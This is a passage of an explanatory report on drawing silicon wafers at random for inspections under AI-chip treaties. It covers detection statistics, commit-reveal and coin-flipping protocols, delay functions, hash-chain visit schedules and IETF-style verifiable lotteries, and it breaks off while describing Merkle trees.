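# Unpredictable and verifiably random selection of wafers for treaty inspection

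## What is drawn in a chip factory and what a sound draw requires

Random wafer inspection is a proposed way of checking that a country keeps to a treaty limiting chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Inspectors would visit a declared chip factory, pick silicon wafers at random and examine what the factory has been making on them. A random sample of a few hundred wafers can give good evidence about ten thousand, provided the factory had no chance to prepare the sample. Proposals for AI agreements have called for random samples of chips since at least 2023, but they give very little detail about who would choose the sample, by what method, or how a government accused on the basis of it could check that the choice was honest.

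### Wafers, dies and lots

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern factories, on which many chips are made at once. Each chip is called a die, both before and after it is cut from the wafer. A wafer holds about sixty of the largest AI dies. The factory, or fab, builds the chips in patterned layers over several months, moving the wafers between machines in lots, which are groups of usually up to 25 wafers that share one closed carrier. Finished wafers go to packaging plants, which cut out the dies and, for AI processors, mount stacks of high-speed memory beside them.

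The operator is the company that runs the fab, and the inspectorate is the body that inspects it for the treaty's parties. A treaty must account for an operator that cheats with its government's help. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Fabs are still an attractive place to inspect because, by the same report's count, fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, which then go to data centres around the world.

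What inspectors would look for depends on the treaty. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a cap on the number of chips and a ban on unauthorised designs as examples of rules for fabs, and adds that new chips might have to contain agreed control mechanisms. Sampling wafers helps inspectors check designs and mechanisms, but it does little to verify the cap, which requires counting chips.

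Inspectors cannot test every wafer because the conclusive tests are slow and often ruin the part. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), such tests need special facilities, costly equipment and skilled analysts, so laboratories usually keep them for small statistical samples, high-risk lots and devices already under suspicion. The most thorough test is delayering, in which a laboratory strips the chip one layer at a time, scans each layer with an electron microscope and compares the result with the declared design. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that modern chips can have up to 100 layers. To save time, they propose taking many copies of the same chip, stripping each to a different depth and scanning them all at once. With one copy per layer, this could use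 up more dies than a whole wafer of large AI processors provides. Even then, a pass does not prove that the chip is sound, since Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that no single technique protects sufficiently against tampering in design and manufacture.

Inspectors might also want half-finished wafers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest inspecting a sample of chips "potentially midway through production". At that stage the wafer is still in the fab, and wiring may not yet cover its transistors. But some identifying features are missing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think AI chips are easy to recognise, partly by their large high-bandwidth memory. That memory is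 added only at the packaging plant, so an inspector with a bare wafer has to rely on the die's layout.

### What AI treaty proposals say about the choice

Most proposals concentrate on data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that seven include inspections of data centres, while three include inspections of fabs. Those three are Wasil and colleagues' proposal, Scher and Thiergart's, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). The comparison slightly understates the proposal by Baker and colleagues, which is not credited with fab inspections but would have laboratories take apart a random sample of chips.

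The oldest and fullest description is in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker sketched how the methods of nuclear inspectors might carry over to AI chips, while stressing that the sketch was not a policy recommendation. At fabs, it includes instruments on the machines to measure output, monitors at the gates, checks of the building's layout, and inspections to detect tampering and diversion. In a typical inspection, the inspectors would name a random sample of chip identifiers and the operator would have to produce the matching chips. Baker proposed that inspections often be "short-notice, randomly timed", and that data centres and storage sites keep chips for a minimum period, here called the hold time, so that nobody could claim to have just shipped the ones selected. Baker gave a formula for the sample size but did not explain how inspectors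 would generate the sample or show the operator that it was random.

Later work still lacks a sampling method. Scher and Thiergart propose checking "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" and rate physical inspection of fabs as highly feasible within a year, but their entries on fabs include no selection procedure. Wasil and colleagues mention a sample without explaining how to draw it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes monitoring fabrication through chip designs or independent teardowns, again without a sampling method. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues comes closest to a legal text. Its Article VI starts monitoring at fabrication and halts AI chip production wherever monitoring is not feasible, but it leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that has not been written. All these passages use the chip as the unit, although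 a fab floor holds wafers in carriers.

No fab has been inspected under an AI agreement, because no agreement providing for such inspections is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places international proposals for them at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist. AMC Insights (2026), which compares monitoring clauses in past treaties, treats AI treaty monitoring as something still to come. Ansari nevertheless rates periodic or surprise inspections, including those of fabs, as deployable today. That rating is based on precedents from other regimes, chiefly nuclear ones, and provides little information about picking a wafer out of a running production line.

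### When to visit, which lots, which wafers

An inspection involves three random choices, and the word "draw" will serve for each of them.

Inspectors first need a date. Because production takes months, inspectors arriving on any day will find many wafers that were started in earlier months or will be finished in later ones, but finished wafers can leave the factory within days unless the treaty sets a hold time. An operator who learns the date early can remove forbidden lots without knowing anything else about the inspectors' plans.

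Fabs move and track wafers by the carrier, so taking a few complete lots would be simplest to organise. It can also be a poor use of the inspectors' effort, as the figures below show.

Last, inspectors pick wafers within a lot, or dies on a wafer. One die is enough if every die on the wafer has the same design. But fabs can put several designs on one wafer, so an operator could hide a few forbidden dies among permitted ones.

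### The chance of catching a violation

Suppose an operator lists 10,000 wafers, 100 of which carry forbidden chips, and inspectors draw 300 so that every wafer has the same chance of being picked. Suppose also that the laboratory recognises every forbidden wafer it receives. The first wafer drawn is permitted with probability 9,900/10,000. If it is, the next is permitted with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on down to 9,601/9,701 for the last. Multiplying the 300 fractions gives a 4.7 per cent chance that the inspectors miss every forbidden wafer, so they catch at least one about 95 per cent of the time.

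A shorter formula comes very close. With N wafers on the list, M of them in violation and n drawn:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − M/N)^n

Baker's formula is this one turned round, to give the number of items that inspectors must examine for a chosen chance of detection p:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

For a 95 per cent chance in the example the answer is about 298.

The chance of detection depends far more on the share of forbidden wafers than on the length of the list. Three hundred draws still give a 95 per cent chance if 1,000 wafers in 100,000 are forbidden. If only ten in 10,000 are forbidden, the chance drops to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need about 2,600 draws to bring it back to 95 per cent. If only one in 10,000 is forbidden, 300 draws give a 3 per cent chance.

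How much that matters depends on how small a violation the treaty is meant to catch. A hundred wafers hold up to 6,000 large AI dies, somewhat fewer than the 10,000 chips that Baker took as the low end for a serious violation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is far stricter, forbidding unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s (an AI processor made by Nvidia). One wafer could supply several such clusters. Random sampling on this scale can catch sustained cheating but will usually miss a one-off violation.

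The way inspectors spread their 300 wafers over the lots matters as well. Take the same 10,000 wafers in 400 full lots, and let the operator either fill four lots with forbidden wafers or hide one in each of 100 lots:

| How inspectors draw 300 wafers | Four lots entirely forbidden | One forbidden wafer in each of 100 lots |
|---|---|---|
| 12 complete lots | 12% | 97% |
| 300 wafers from the whole list | 95% | 95% |
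| One wafer from each of 300 lots | 99.6% | 95% |

A lot normally goes through the fab as a unit, so an operator making forbidden chips would probably fill whole lots with them. Drawing a dozen complete lots would then be close to useless.

All these percentages assume that the operator learns the selection too late to act on it. If the operator knows the 300 numbers in time, it can swap the forbidden wafers among them, on average only three, for innocent ones, and the chance of detection falls to zero. Drawing 3,000 wafers does not help, because the operator can still swap the forbidden ones, now about 30. Partial knowledge also weakens the inspection. If the operator manages to replace each selected forbidden wafer nine times out of ten, the chance of detection falls from 95 to 26 per cent, as if the inspectors had drawn 30 wafers instead of 300.

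### Four requirements

A sound draw has to meet four requirements, and different parties have reason to break each of them.

1. **The operator cannot foresee the result.** This goes for the date as much as for the wafers. The operator has the plainest motive for finding out, but the host government has better means: it can watch visa applications and flights, listen in on the inspectors, or recruit one of them. An inspectorate can also give the game away innocently, by falling into habits.

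2. **No party can steer the result.** In the standard example a fair draw misses every forbidden wafer 4.7 per cent of the time. An operator who could reject unwelcome draws on some pretext would therefore need about 21 attempts on average to get a harmless one. If a computer works out the selection from a seed (a random number fed into a fixed public rule), trying 21 seeds takes no time at all. Other parties may want to steer as well. A rival government could aim the draw at wafers whose designs it would like to copy, and Baker and colleagues suggest that inspected states may find it easier to trust a third-party inspectorate for fear of this sort of theft.

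3. **Every party can check the result afterwards.** An inspectorate could pass off a hand-picked sample as a random one, to spare a friendly government or to embarrass an unfriendly one. The lack of a check would also suit a guilty government, which could answer any finding by saying that the inspectors had rigged the choice.

4. **The list is complete, and inspectors can reach every wafer on it.** *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes the basic point about chip inspections in general: inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of what should be there. An operator who leaves all 100 forbidden wafers off the list is as safe from the draw as one who knows the selection in advance. Listing a wafer while keeping it somewhere that inspectors cannot get at has the same effect.

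The draw cannot ensure that the operator's list is complete, because it selects only from the wafers on that list. Finding unlisted wafers requires the other measures in Baker's sketch, such as instruments on the machines, records of purchased materials and monitors at the gates. The inspectorate can stop the operator from altering the list once the draw is under way by having the operator publish a commitment to it beforehand, which is a code that would expose any later change.

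### Secret draws and public draws

It is hard to make a selection that both surprises the operator and can be proven random to others. An inspector who walks onto the fab floor and picks wafer numbers privately gives the operator almost no time to react, but nobody else can tell whether the numbers were random, whether a superior supplied them, or whether the inspector was avoiding one corner of the building. A public lottery with a published seed and rule removes these doubts because anyone can recompute the selection, but the operator can do so as quickly as anyone else.

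Baker and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for verification methods in general. Open methods can earn trust from all sides because everyone can test them, but openness also helps a cheat find ways around them. They suggest that perhaps some details should be public and others confidential. For a draw, the natural split is between the rule, which can be public for years, and the seed, which must not exist, or must stay hidden, until the last moment.

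The remaining issue is notice, the time between when the operator learns the selection and when the inspectors get the wafers. Because the list is already fixed, the operator can no longer change which wafers are on it, but with enough notice might still change what is in the carrier. An hour's notice may be harmless if inspectors are already in the fab with the carriers in sight, but far too long if they are still at the airport.

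## Random choice between parties that distrust each other

The parties to a treaty need a seed, but none would accept a number that another party simply announced. Cryptographers have studied this problem since the early 1980s, usually as two people tossing a coin over the telephone. Their theorems apply unchanged to wafers, but they cover only how the seed is generated.

### Commitments

Most of the solutions use commitments, and the commonest kind of commitment needs only a hash function. This is a public procedure that turns any text into a code of fixed length. Anyone can compute the code in an instant, but nobody has a practical way of working back from the code to the text, or of finding two texts with the same code. To commit to a value v, a party picks a long random number r (the salt) and publishes

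c = H(v, r)

where H is the hash function. To open the commitment later, the party publishes v and r, and everybody else recomputes the code.

A commitment is hiding if nobody can learn anything about v from c, and binding if the party cannot open c as some other value. The salt is needed for hiding. If an operator committed to the design on each wafer without a salt, a rival could hash the wafer's number together with each known design until the result matched the commitment. Long random numbers are impossible to guess this way, and in *SoK*, a survey of protocols for public randomness, Choi, Manoj and Bonneau accept a plain hash for values from a large enough set.

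How long the two properties must last depends on what the commitment contains. A contribution to a seed has to stay hidden and fixed only until everyone reveals, perhaps an hour later. The secret behind a year's visit dates has to stay hidden for the year. A wafer list shows how much a fab makes and for whom, so the operator will want it hidden for as long as competitors or foreign armies might care, which could be decades. Anyone can save the published code now and attack it later with better methods. The list has to stay fixed until the last date on which a party may dispute an inspection.

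### A coin toss by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss for the car. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob agree on a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that never gives the same output for two inputs.
2. Alice picks a whole number x at random and sends Bob f(x).
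3. Bob guesses whether x is odd or even.
4. Alice sends x. Bob checks that it gives the f(x) he received, and both can see whether he guessed right.

Alice cannot change x after hearing the guess, and Bob's guess is no better than chance as long as f(x) reveals nothing about whether x is odd. Blum was not sure that such a function exists, so his full version relies on arithmetic for secrecy. Bob multiplies two secret primes, each leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product n. Alice picks x and sends the remainder of x² after division by n. This remainder has four possible roots, which form two pairs that a quick calculation can tell apart. Bob guesses which pair contains Alice's x.

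If n = 21 and Alice picks 2, she sends 4. The numbers 5, 16 and 19 also give 4, and the pairs are 2 with 19 and 5 with 16. Bob sees only the 4, so he can only guess which pair Alice's number came from, however powerful his computer. Alice could cheat by naming a root from the other pair, but anyone who knows a root from each pair can find the secret primes. In this example, 5 − 2 = 3, which is one of them. Blum judged that if the primes had 80 digits, Alice would be unable to cheat this way for about five years, and he barred lawsuits after that.

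Bob can never work out Alice's choice from the code alone, but Alice is prevented from cheating only as long as factoring is hard. No commitment can be secure against unlimited computing power on both sides. If the code reveals nothing about the choice, other openings must exist, and a powerful enough computer could find one. Blum's arrangement suits a confidential wafer list better than the reverse, because a factoring breakthrough in 2045 would not expose the data and would come too late for anyone to forge an opening.

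Breakthroughs in code-breaking have become less hypothetical. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model found new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026) reported further weaknesses, which do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards. BagheeraAltered's *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (2026) pointed out that the companies did not name the algorithms. One of the unaffected standards relies only on hash functions, which is mildly reassuring for hash commitments, and a seed that has to stay secret for an hour is in little danger either way.

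### From two parties to many

Several states can produce a seed together by committing and then revealing:

1. Each party picks a secret random number, its share, and publishes a commitment to it.
2. When all the commitments are in, each party opens its own.
3. Everybody checks the openings and adds up the shares, keeping only the remainder after division by an agreed large number. That remainder is the seed.

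Without the commitments, the last party to send its share could choose the result. Choi and colleagues give an example with three participants, in which the third reads the first two shares and then sends the number that brings the total to the value it wants.

With the commitments, one honest share is enough to make the seed random, provided that everyone reveals. Suppose the seed is a number from 0 to 9,999 and the other parties' shares add up to 7,312. An honest share is equally likely to be any of the 10,000 numbers, so the seed is too, and the same is true for any other sum. The other parties could bias the seed only by matching their shares to the honest one, which they have not seen when they commit. A party can therefore be sure that the seed is random by contributing a good random number, even if it believes that all the others are colluding. This is a strong reason to give the inspected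 state a share, since it could hardly complain afterwards that the draw was rigged.

If the parties combine their shares by subtraction or the exclusive-or operation, one party could copy another's commitment, wait for the other to open it, and repeat the same opening, so that the two shares cancel out. Putting each party's name inside its commitment prevents this.

### The last to reveal

The party that reveals its share last learns the seed before anyone else. It cannot change its share, but if it dislikes the seed, it can withhold the share and claim a power cut. Blum anticipated this and assumed a judge who could compel Alice or Bob to finish the protocol, but states have no such judge.

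In the standard example, a cheat that can refuse once and force a redraw escapes when the first draw is harmless (a 4.7 per cent chance), or when the first is harmful and the second harmless:

0.047 + 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.09

So one refusal raises its chance of escape from about 5 to about 9 per cent. Ten refusals raise it to 41 per cent.

Leaving out the missing share instead of starting again does not help, because the cheat can then choose between the total with its share and the total without it, which again gives it two draws. Ethereum, a large blockchain, uses a similar method to choose the participants who propose its blocks, and *RANDAO-based RNG* (2024) describes how the last contributor can publish as usual or pretend to be absent. Colluding parties have more choices. Four who reveal last can choose among 16 combinations of presence and absence, which in the standard example gives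 them a 54 per cent chance of a harmless draw. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) proposes an extra round that randomises the order of revealing, so that a cheat cannot count on being last. In a treaty with two blocs, however, the last to reveal will still be a party from the cheat's bloc about half the time.

### Cleve's theorem

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no cleverer exchange of messages removes this advantage. Let two parties swap messages for r rounds and then each write down a bit, 0 or 1. Suppose that their bits agree with probability ½ + ε when both are honest. Then one party has a way of cheating that shifts the other's bit away from even odds by at least

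ε / (4r + 1)

If honest parties always agree, ε is ½, and a ten-round protocol allows a shift of at least 1.2 percentage points.

The proof considers each party's fallback bit, the bit it would output if the other party stopped responding. Before any messages are sent, the two fallback bits are independent and match only by chance. By the end, they match as often as the protocol requires. Agreement must therefore rise at some point, when one party's fallback bit already reflects information that the other's does not. Cleve defined 4r + 1 simple cheating strategies. In one, the cheater quits at the start. In each of the others, the cheater plays honestly up to a certain round, then quits either at once or one round later, depending on its own fallback bit. The average bias of these strategies is at least the figure in the formula, so at least one of them must achieve that much bias.

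The cheating party needs no more computing power than an honest one and does not break any cryptography. The theorem assumes that the cheating party has time to work out its fallback before its next message is due, that no trusted outsider supplies the randomness, and that the honest party must produce a bit even if the other quits. With more than two parties, Cleve showed that some bias is unavoidable if half or more of them may be cheating. If most are honest, protocols with negligible bias exist.

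More rounds reduce the bias. Cleve described a protocol in which the two parties toss r coins one after another and take the majority, so that a party that quits spoils one toss and rarely changes the outcome. The bias is proportional to 1/√r, or about one per cent for 10,000 tosses. Beimel, Omri and Orlov note in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that the best known protocols did no better for more than two decades. The protocol would be a poor way to choose wafers, because after a walkout the remaining party finishes with random bits of its own, which third states cannot check.

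### Penalties and spare copies

A treaty need not assume that the draw must continue after a party walks out. If it treats a refusal to reveal as a violation as serious as a forbidden wafer, an operator's government gains nothing by refusing. Blockchain schemes use a financial penalty instead. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) describes refusal as an attempt to "hit the reset button" and proposes that anyone who tries it lose a bond. Choi and colleagues add that the bond must exceed what the cheat could gain. That would be hard to arrange here, since Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions to defeat the checks.

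Innocent failures are a harder problem, because nobody can tell them from refusals. A strict rule that penalises every failure would punish a state for a broken cable, and Choi and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit it by blocking a victim's messages. A lenient rule that forgives one failure per draw would leave the 9 per cent in place. The refusing state may also be an ally of the suspect and have no fab of its own, so the penalty has to apply to every party that holds a share.

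Secret sharing lets the other parties recover a share that its owner fails to reveal. When each party commits, it splits its share into pieces and gives one to every other party. A chosen number of pieces, called the threshold, is enough to rebuild the share, and fewer reveal nothing about it. With a threshold of two, the share can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on the line. Any two pieces determine the line and therefore the share, but a single piece is consistent with every possible share. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. In some versions, outsiders can check that the pieces are genuine, so a party can't pass off invalid ones.

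The threshold is the number of pieces needed to rebuild a share, and it determines how many states must collude to cheat. With nine states and a threshold of five, any five can secretly compute the seed early, and it also takes five to block the draw by withholding their pieces. With a threshold of seven, it takes seven to compute the seed early but only three to block the draw. Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues observe in *Good things come to those who wait* that computing the seed early leaves no public trace, while blocking is visible and identifies the culprits. For wafer selection, this favors a high threshold combined with a penalty for blocking. But if the parties split into two equal blocs and each suspects the whole of the other, no threshold satisfies both, as Cleve's theorem would suggest.

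### Slow functions

Another way around the theorem is to give a cheat too little time to calculate. *A random zoo* (Lenstra and Wesolowski, 2015) presents "sloth", a hash function that users can make as slow as they like, and "unicorn", a protocol that uses sloth to generate random numbers nobody can contest. In unicorn, all parties publish their shares openly within a short window. Someone then hashes the shares together and runs sloth on the result to produce the seed. The last party to publish can see every other share but cannot calculate how its own would affect the seed before the window closes. One honest share is enough, and nobody can spoil the draw by refusing to reveal a share, because the shares are already public.

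The function has to be slow even for someone with many computers. A standard choice is to square a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n each time. Every squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not speed up the calculation. Checking the output of sloth took time in proportion to the delay. In 2018 Boneh and colleagues defined the verifiable delay function, whose output comes with a short proof that anyone can check quickly.

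Bonneau and colleagues proved that any protocol that escapes Cleve's theorem must contain at least a weak delay function, a calculation that nobody can speed up. Otherwise, a party could always calculate its fallback bits in time to carry out one of Cleve's cheats. They also showed that a weak delay function is enough to build a protocol that is safe as long as one party is honest. No one has yet proved that such functions exist, so the protocol's safety depends on particular candidates.

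Some candidates have failed. *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on three of them, including MinRoot, which Ethereum had planned to use and for which engineers had already developed a chip. MinRoot's designers wanted no attacker to be more than twice as fast as the reference machine. The attack makes the main step 3.7 times faster with about 34 million processors working in parallel, and 20 times faster with about 540 million. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine, because the estimates ignore the time that processors spend communicating. But each "processor" is only a circuit about the size of a multiplier, and the inspected party in a wafer inspection owns a chip factory. According to the *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot*, the attack took a group of leading cryptographers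 three days. Ethereum put its plans to use MinRoot on hold.

Repeated squaring modulo n has remained unbroken since the 1990s, but anyone who knows the prime factors of n can skip to the answer. Someone trustworthy must therefore create n and delete the factors, and even then a large quantum computer could recover them. Variants without this secret exist but have had less scrutiny.

Even if the function is sound, an operator with faster hardware can learn the selection before everyone else. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) takes a tenfold speed advantage for the attacker as a reasonable estimate. Suppose shares are due between 12:00 and 12:05 and the function takes an ordinary machine an hour. An operator ten times faster needs six minutes, which is longer than the submission window, so it can't steer the draw. But it learns the selection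 at 12:11 and everyone else learns it at 13:05, which gives the operator 54 minutes to interfere with the chosen wafers.

A longer delay would widen the margin against steering but also lengthen the head start. The margin may need to be wider, since Bonneau and colleagues mention a 1990s puzzle that was meant to take 35 years but was solved with three years of computing. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (Shang and Chen, 2026) finds that delays of a few seconds are often too short once an attacker can profit by buying better hardware. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) proposes avoiding the hardware race by using the time signals take to travel between satellites.

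Delay functions can also serve as a backup. Each party commits to its share of the seed in a form that anyone can force open with an hour of computing. If all parties reveal their shares, the seed is available at once. If one refuses, the others can still recover its share, but the refusing party knows the seed an hour before they do. Delay functions are therefore safe for choosing wafers only if inspectors keep the wafer carriers in sight during that hour.

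### Secret visit dates that others can audit

Visit dates raise a different problem, because the inspectorate has to know them before the operator does. The other parties still need a way to confirm that it did not pick them to suit itself. A hash chain allows this. Leslie Lamport proposed such chains in 1981 for one-time passwords, and RFC 1760, an internet document of 1995, describes a login system built on them. For inspections it could work as follows:

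1. Before the year begins, the inspectorate picks a secret random number s₃₆₅. It hashes this to get s₃₆₄, hashes that to get s₃₆₃, and so on down to s₀, which it publishes as its commitment.
2. The treaty's parties, including the inspected state, then produce a public random number R.
3. On the morning of day i, the inspectorate hashes sᵢ together with R and reads the result as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is below 12/365, it visits that day.
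4. When the day is over, it publishes sᵢ. Anyone can check that sᵢ hashes to the value published the day before, and work out whether a visit was due.

Hashing is one-way, so the values already published do not help anyone predict later days. An unjustified or skipped visit becomes apparent the next morning.

Without R, the inspectorate could cheat by testing secrets before committing to one. About 37 per cent of all possible secrets produce no visits in June, so an official who wanted to spare a friendly government that month would need about three tries to find one. Choi and colleagues point out that in secret lotteries generally, some of which use hash chains, the holder must commit to the secret before it can test what the secret will produce. Adding R afterwards gives the inspectorate dates that it could not choose and that nobody else knows. Blum's protocol did the same for Alice. The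 parties can protect R with a slow function with no drawback, because seeing R early reveals no dates.

A verifiable random function is an alternative to a hash chain. An internet draft by Goldberg defines it as a hash that only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone with the public key can check. The inspectorate could use it to prove what the rule required on one day without publishing the values for earlier days. But the versions in the draft use RSA or elliptic curves, while a hash chain needs only a hash function.

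### A quota of visits or a daily chance

If the number of visits per year is fixed, as governments and budget offices would probably prefer, the operator knows after the last visit that it is safe until New Year. With 12 visits a year on random days, this safe period averages 27 days, and in about one year in three it starts before December. A month is too short to make a wafer from start to finish, but long enough to complete forbidden lots already in production and ship them.

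An independent chance of 12 in 365 each day gives the same average without this weakness:

| | Quota of 12 visits | Daily chance of 12 in 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits in a year | always 12 | 5 to 19 in 97% of years |
| Chance of 30 clear days, from 1 January | 35% | 37% |
| Chance of 30 clear days after the twelfth visit, with 30 or more days left | 100% | 37% |

Under the daily rule, the operator cannot use past visits to predict the next one. A team that left yesterday is as likely to come back today as on any other day. An operator that needs 90 clear days has a 5 per cent chance of getting them, whenever it starts. The rule also makes the inspectorate's workload uneven, and about one year in a hundred will bring more than 20 visits. The inspectorate needs a reserve of money and staff for such years, because running out of either would in effect bring back the quota.

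### If the inspectorate leaks

A hash chain has one secret, and anyone who holds it can work out every remaining inspection date. A bribed official could therefore sell the whole year's dates at once. The audit would not detect the leak, because the inspectors would still arrive on the days the rule required.

The inspectorate can split the secret among several officials so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to recover it, which prevents a single traitor from leaking it alone. It can also use a new chain each month to limit how much any one leak reveals. Adding a fresh public number from a beacon to each morning's calculation gives stronger protection. Nobody, including the inspectors, can then know in advance whether there will be a visit. An operator with the stolen secret finds out that morning, at the same time as the inspectors, so it gets hours of warning instead of months.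 The inspectors must live near the fab, because a team that has to book flights cannot wait for the morning's number.

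## From a fixed wafer list to a selection anyone can check

Once the parties have a seed that none of them chose, they need a rule that uses it to select 300 wafers from the list. Anyone who applies the rule to the same seed and list must get the same wafers. No fab is known to use such a rule, but engineers have one for choosing committee members, and arms control researchers have designed similar ones for secret inventories of missiles and warheads.

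### A committee chosen by lottery

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, fills its nominating committee by drawing ten names at random from a pool of volunteers. In some early years a member of the clergy or the chair's spouse picked slips of paper out of a container. Eastlake (2004), in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection*, better known as RFC 3797, described a method that outsiders can check:

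1. The administrator publishes a numbered list of volunteers and allows time for disputes about who belongs on it.
2. The administrator publishes the exact rule and names the future lottery drawings that will supply the seed.
3. After the drawings, the administrator writes the winning numbers in a set format as one string of text. Hashing this string with a counter gives a series of very large numbers.
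4. With 25 volunteers, the administrator divides the first large number by 25. The remainder plus one is the list position of the first person chosen. Dividing the second number by 24 picks one of the remaining 24, and so on.

The set format matters because newspapers may print lottery numbers either in the order drawn or in order of size, and a different order would produce a different committee. Share prices turned out to be a poor source because trading halts and mergers led to disputes over which figure to use. Eastlake recommends three or four sources, with a strong one last, because someone with a little influence over a weak final source could work out which result they wanted and push for it.

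The IETF still used this method in its *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026), with winning numbers from lotteries in New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Western Australia. Volunteers can check the chair's arithmetic on a public web page, the *IETF NOMCOM Selection Calculator*, which reruns the selection from the names and the winning numbers.

Removing a single name from the list changes all the divisors and may change every choice, so Eastlake insists that the numbering stay fixed after publication. Doubtful names remain on the list, and the administrator skips them if they are selected. A fab would have to do the same with wafers that broke or left the building after the operator fixed the list.

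### One number for each wafer

Thomson (2023), in *A Verifiable Random Selection Process*, proposed a rule that handles changes better. The organiser, or facilitator, first publishes the last value of a hash chain, the source that will later supply the randomness, and a label for every option. When the randomness arrives, the facilitator reveals the preceding value in the chain and hashes it with the randomness to make a key. A keyed hash function then gives each label a pseudorandom number, which looks random to anyone without the key. The facilitator selects the options with the lowest numbers.

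Each number depends only on the key and the label, so striking out one wafer leaves the order of the others unchanged. However, whoever chooses the labels could search for ones that produce favorable numbers. Thomson therefore requires the facilitator to publish the labels before the randomness exists, and warns that a seed with few possible values would let a cheater calculate every outcome in advance. A fab operator should not be free to invent labels, and plain line numbers from 1 to 10,000 would be enough.

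### Substitutes

Volunteers fall ill or change their minds, so a committee needs substitutes. In a draft revision of his method (2024), Eastlake distinguishes two cases. If the rules exclude a volunteer, for example because two people with the same sponsor already have seats, the administrator moves on to the next name. If a volunteer declines or cannot be reached, moving on would let that person hand the seat to someone whose name is already public. The administrator can instead reveal another value from a hash chain and reshuffle the remaining names. Such cases are common. For 2022–23, it took 14 names to fill the ten seats.

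Thomson's draft uses a hash chain for the same purpose, but Thomson admits that this gives the facilitator some influence. Because the facilitator made the chain, only the facilitator knows who the substitute will be once the lottery numbers are out. A facilitator who prefers the substitute can make only a half-hearted effort to contact the person selected. In Thomson's example, a committee picks paint colours at random. The supplier cannot find enough "lavenderblush", a second draw produces "aqua", and people murmur that the supplier is related to the facilitator. After the IETF had used a version of the process in a real selection, Thomson (2023), in *The NomCom replacement selection process (with seed)*, advised against using it again and preferred to announce a new source of randomness for each replacement.

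Fresh randomness would remove the facilitator's advantage, but the operator has custody of the wafers and could still withhold a selected one. Any eligible volunteer can stand in for another, but inspecting a permitted wafer reveals nothing about the forbidden wafer it replaces. If the operator reports the three or so forbidden wafers in the standard sample as broken, each randomly drawn replacement has a 99 per cent chance of being permitted. The treaty therefore needs a missing-item rule, under which failure to produce a selected wafer by the deadline counts as a violation. Exclusions under the rules also need care, because if the draw skips wafers listed as scrap, the operator will list its forbidden wafers as scrap.

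### Why the list must come before the seed

An operator that knows the seed before it fixes the list can work out which 300 lines will be selected and put its forbidden wafers on other lines. The parties could make this harder by hashing the seed together with the operator's commitment to the list. Any change to the list would then produce a new selection, so the operator could no longer work out which lines are safe and then move its forbidden wafers to them.

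It could still keep trying, however. Each version of the list has a 4.7 per cent chance of producing a selection that misses every forbidden wafer. The chance that at least one version in 100 does so is

1 − 0.953^100 ≈ 0.99

An operator who knows the seed could test 100 versions of the wafer list on a laptop in seconds. Swapping two permitted wafers is enough to make a new version, so the changes need not look suspicious. If the operator must commit to one version before the seed exists, it gets only one try.

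The IETF faced a mild form of this problem in 2025. Its *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* allowed challenges to the list until 7 July. After feedback about the timing of the lotteries, the chair announced in *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) that all four would now take place on 8 and 9 July, so that nobody could challenge a name after seeing the winning numbers.

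### Opening one line of a secret list

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, lets an operator commit to its whole list and later prove what was on one line without publishing the other lines. If the operator hashed the whole text at once, it would have to publish everything to prove a single line. To build the tree, the operator hashes each line with its own salt, hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one code remains. At first, the operator publishes only this last code, called the root.

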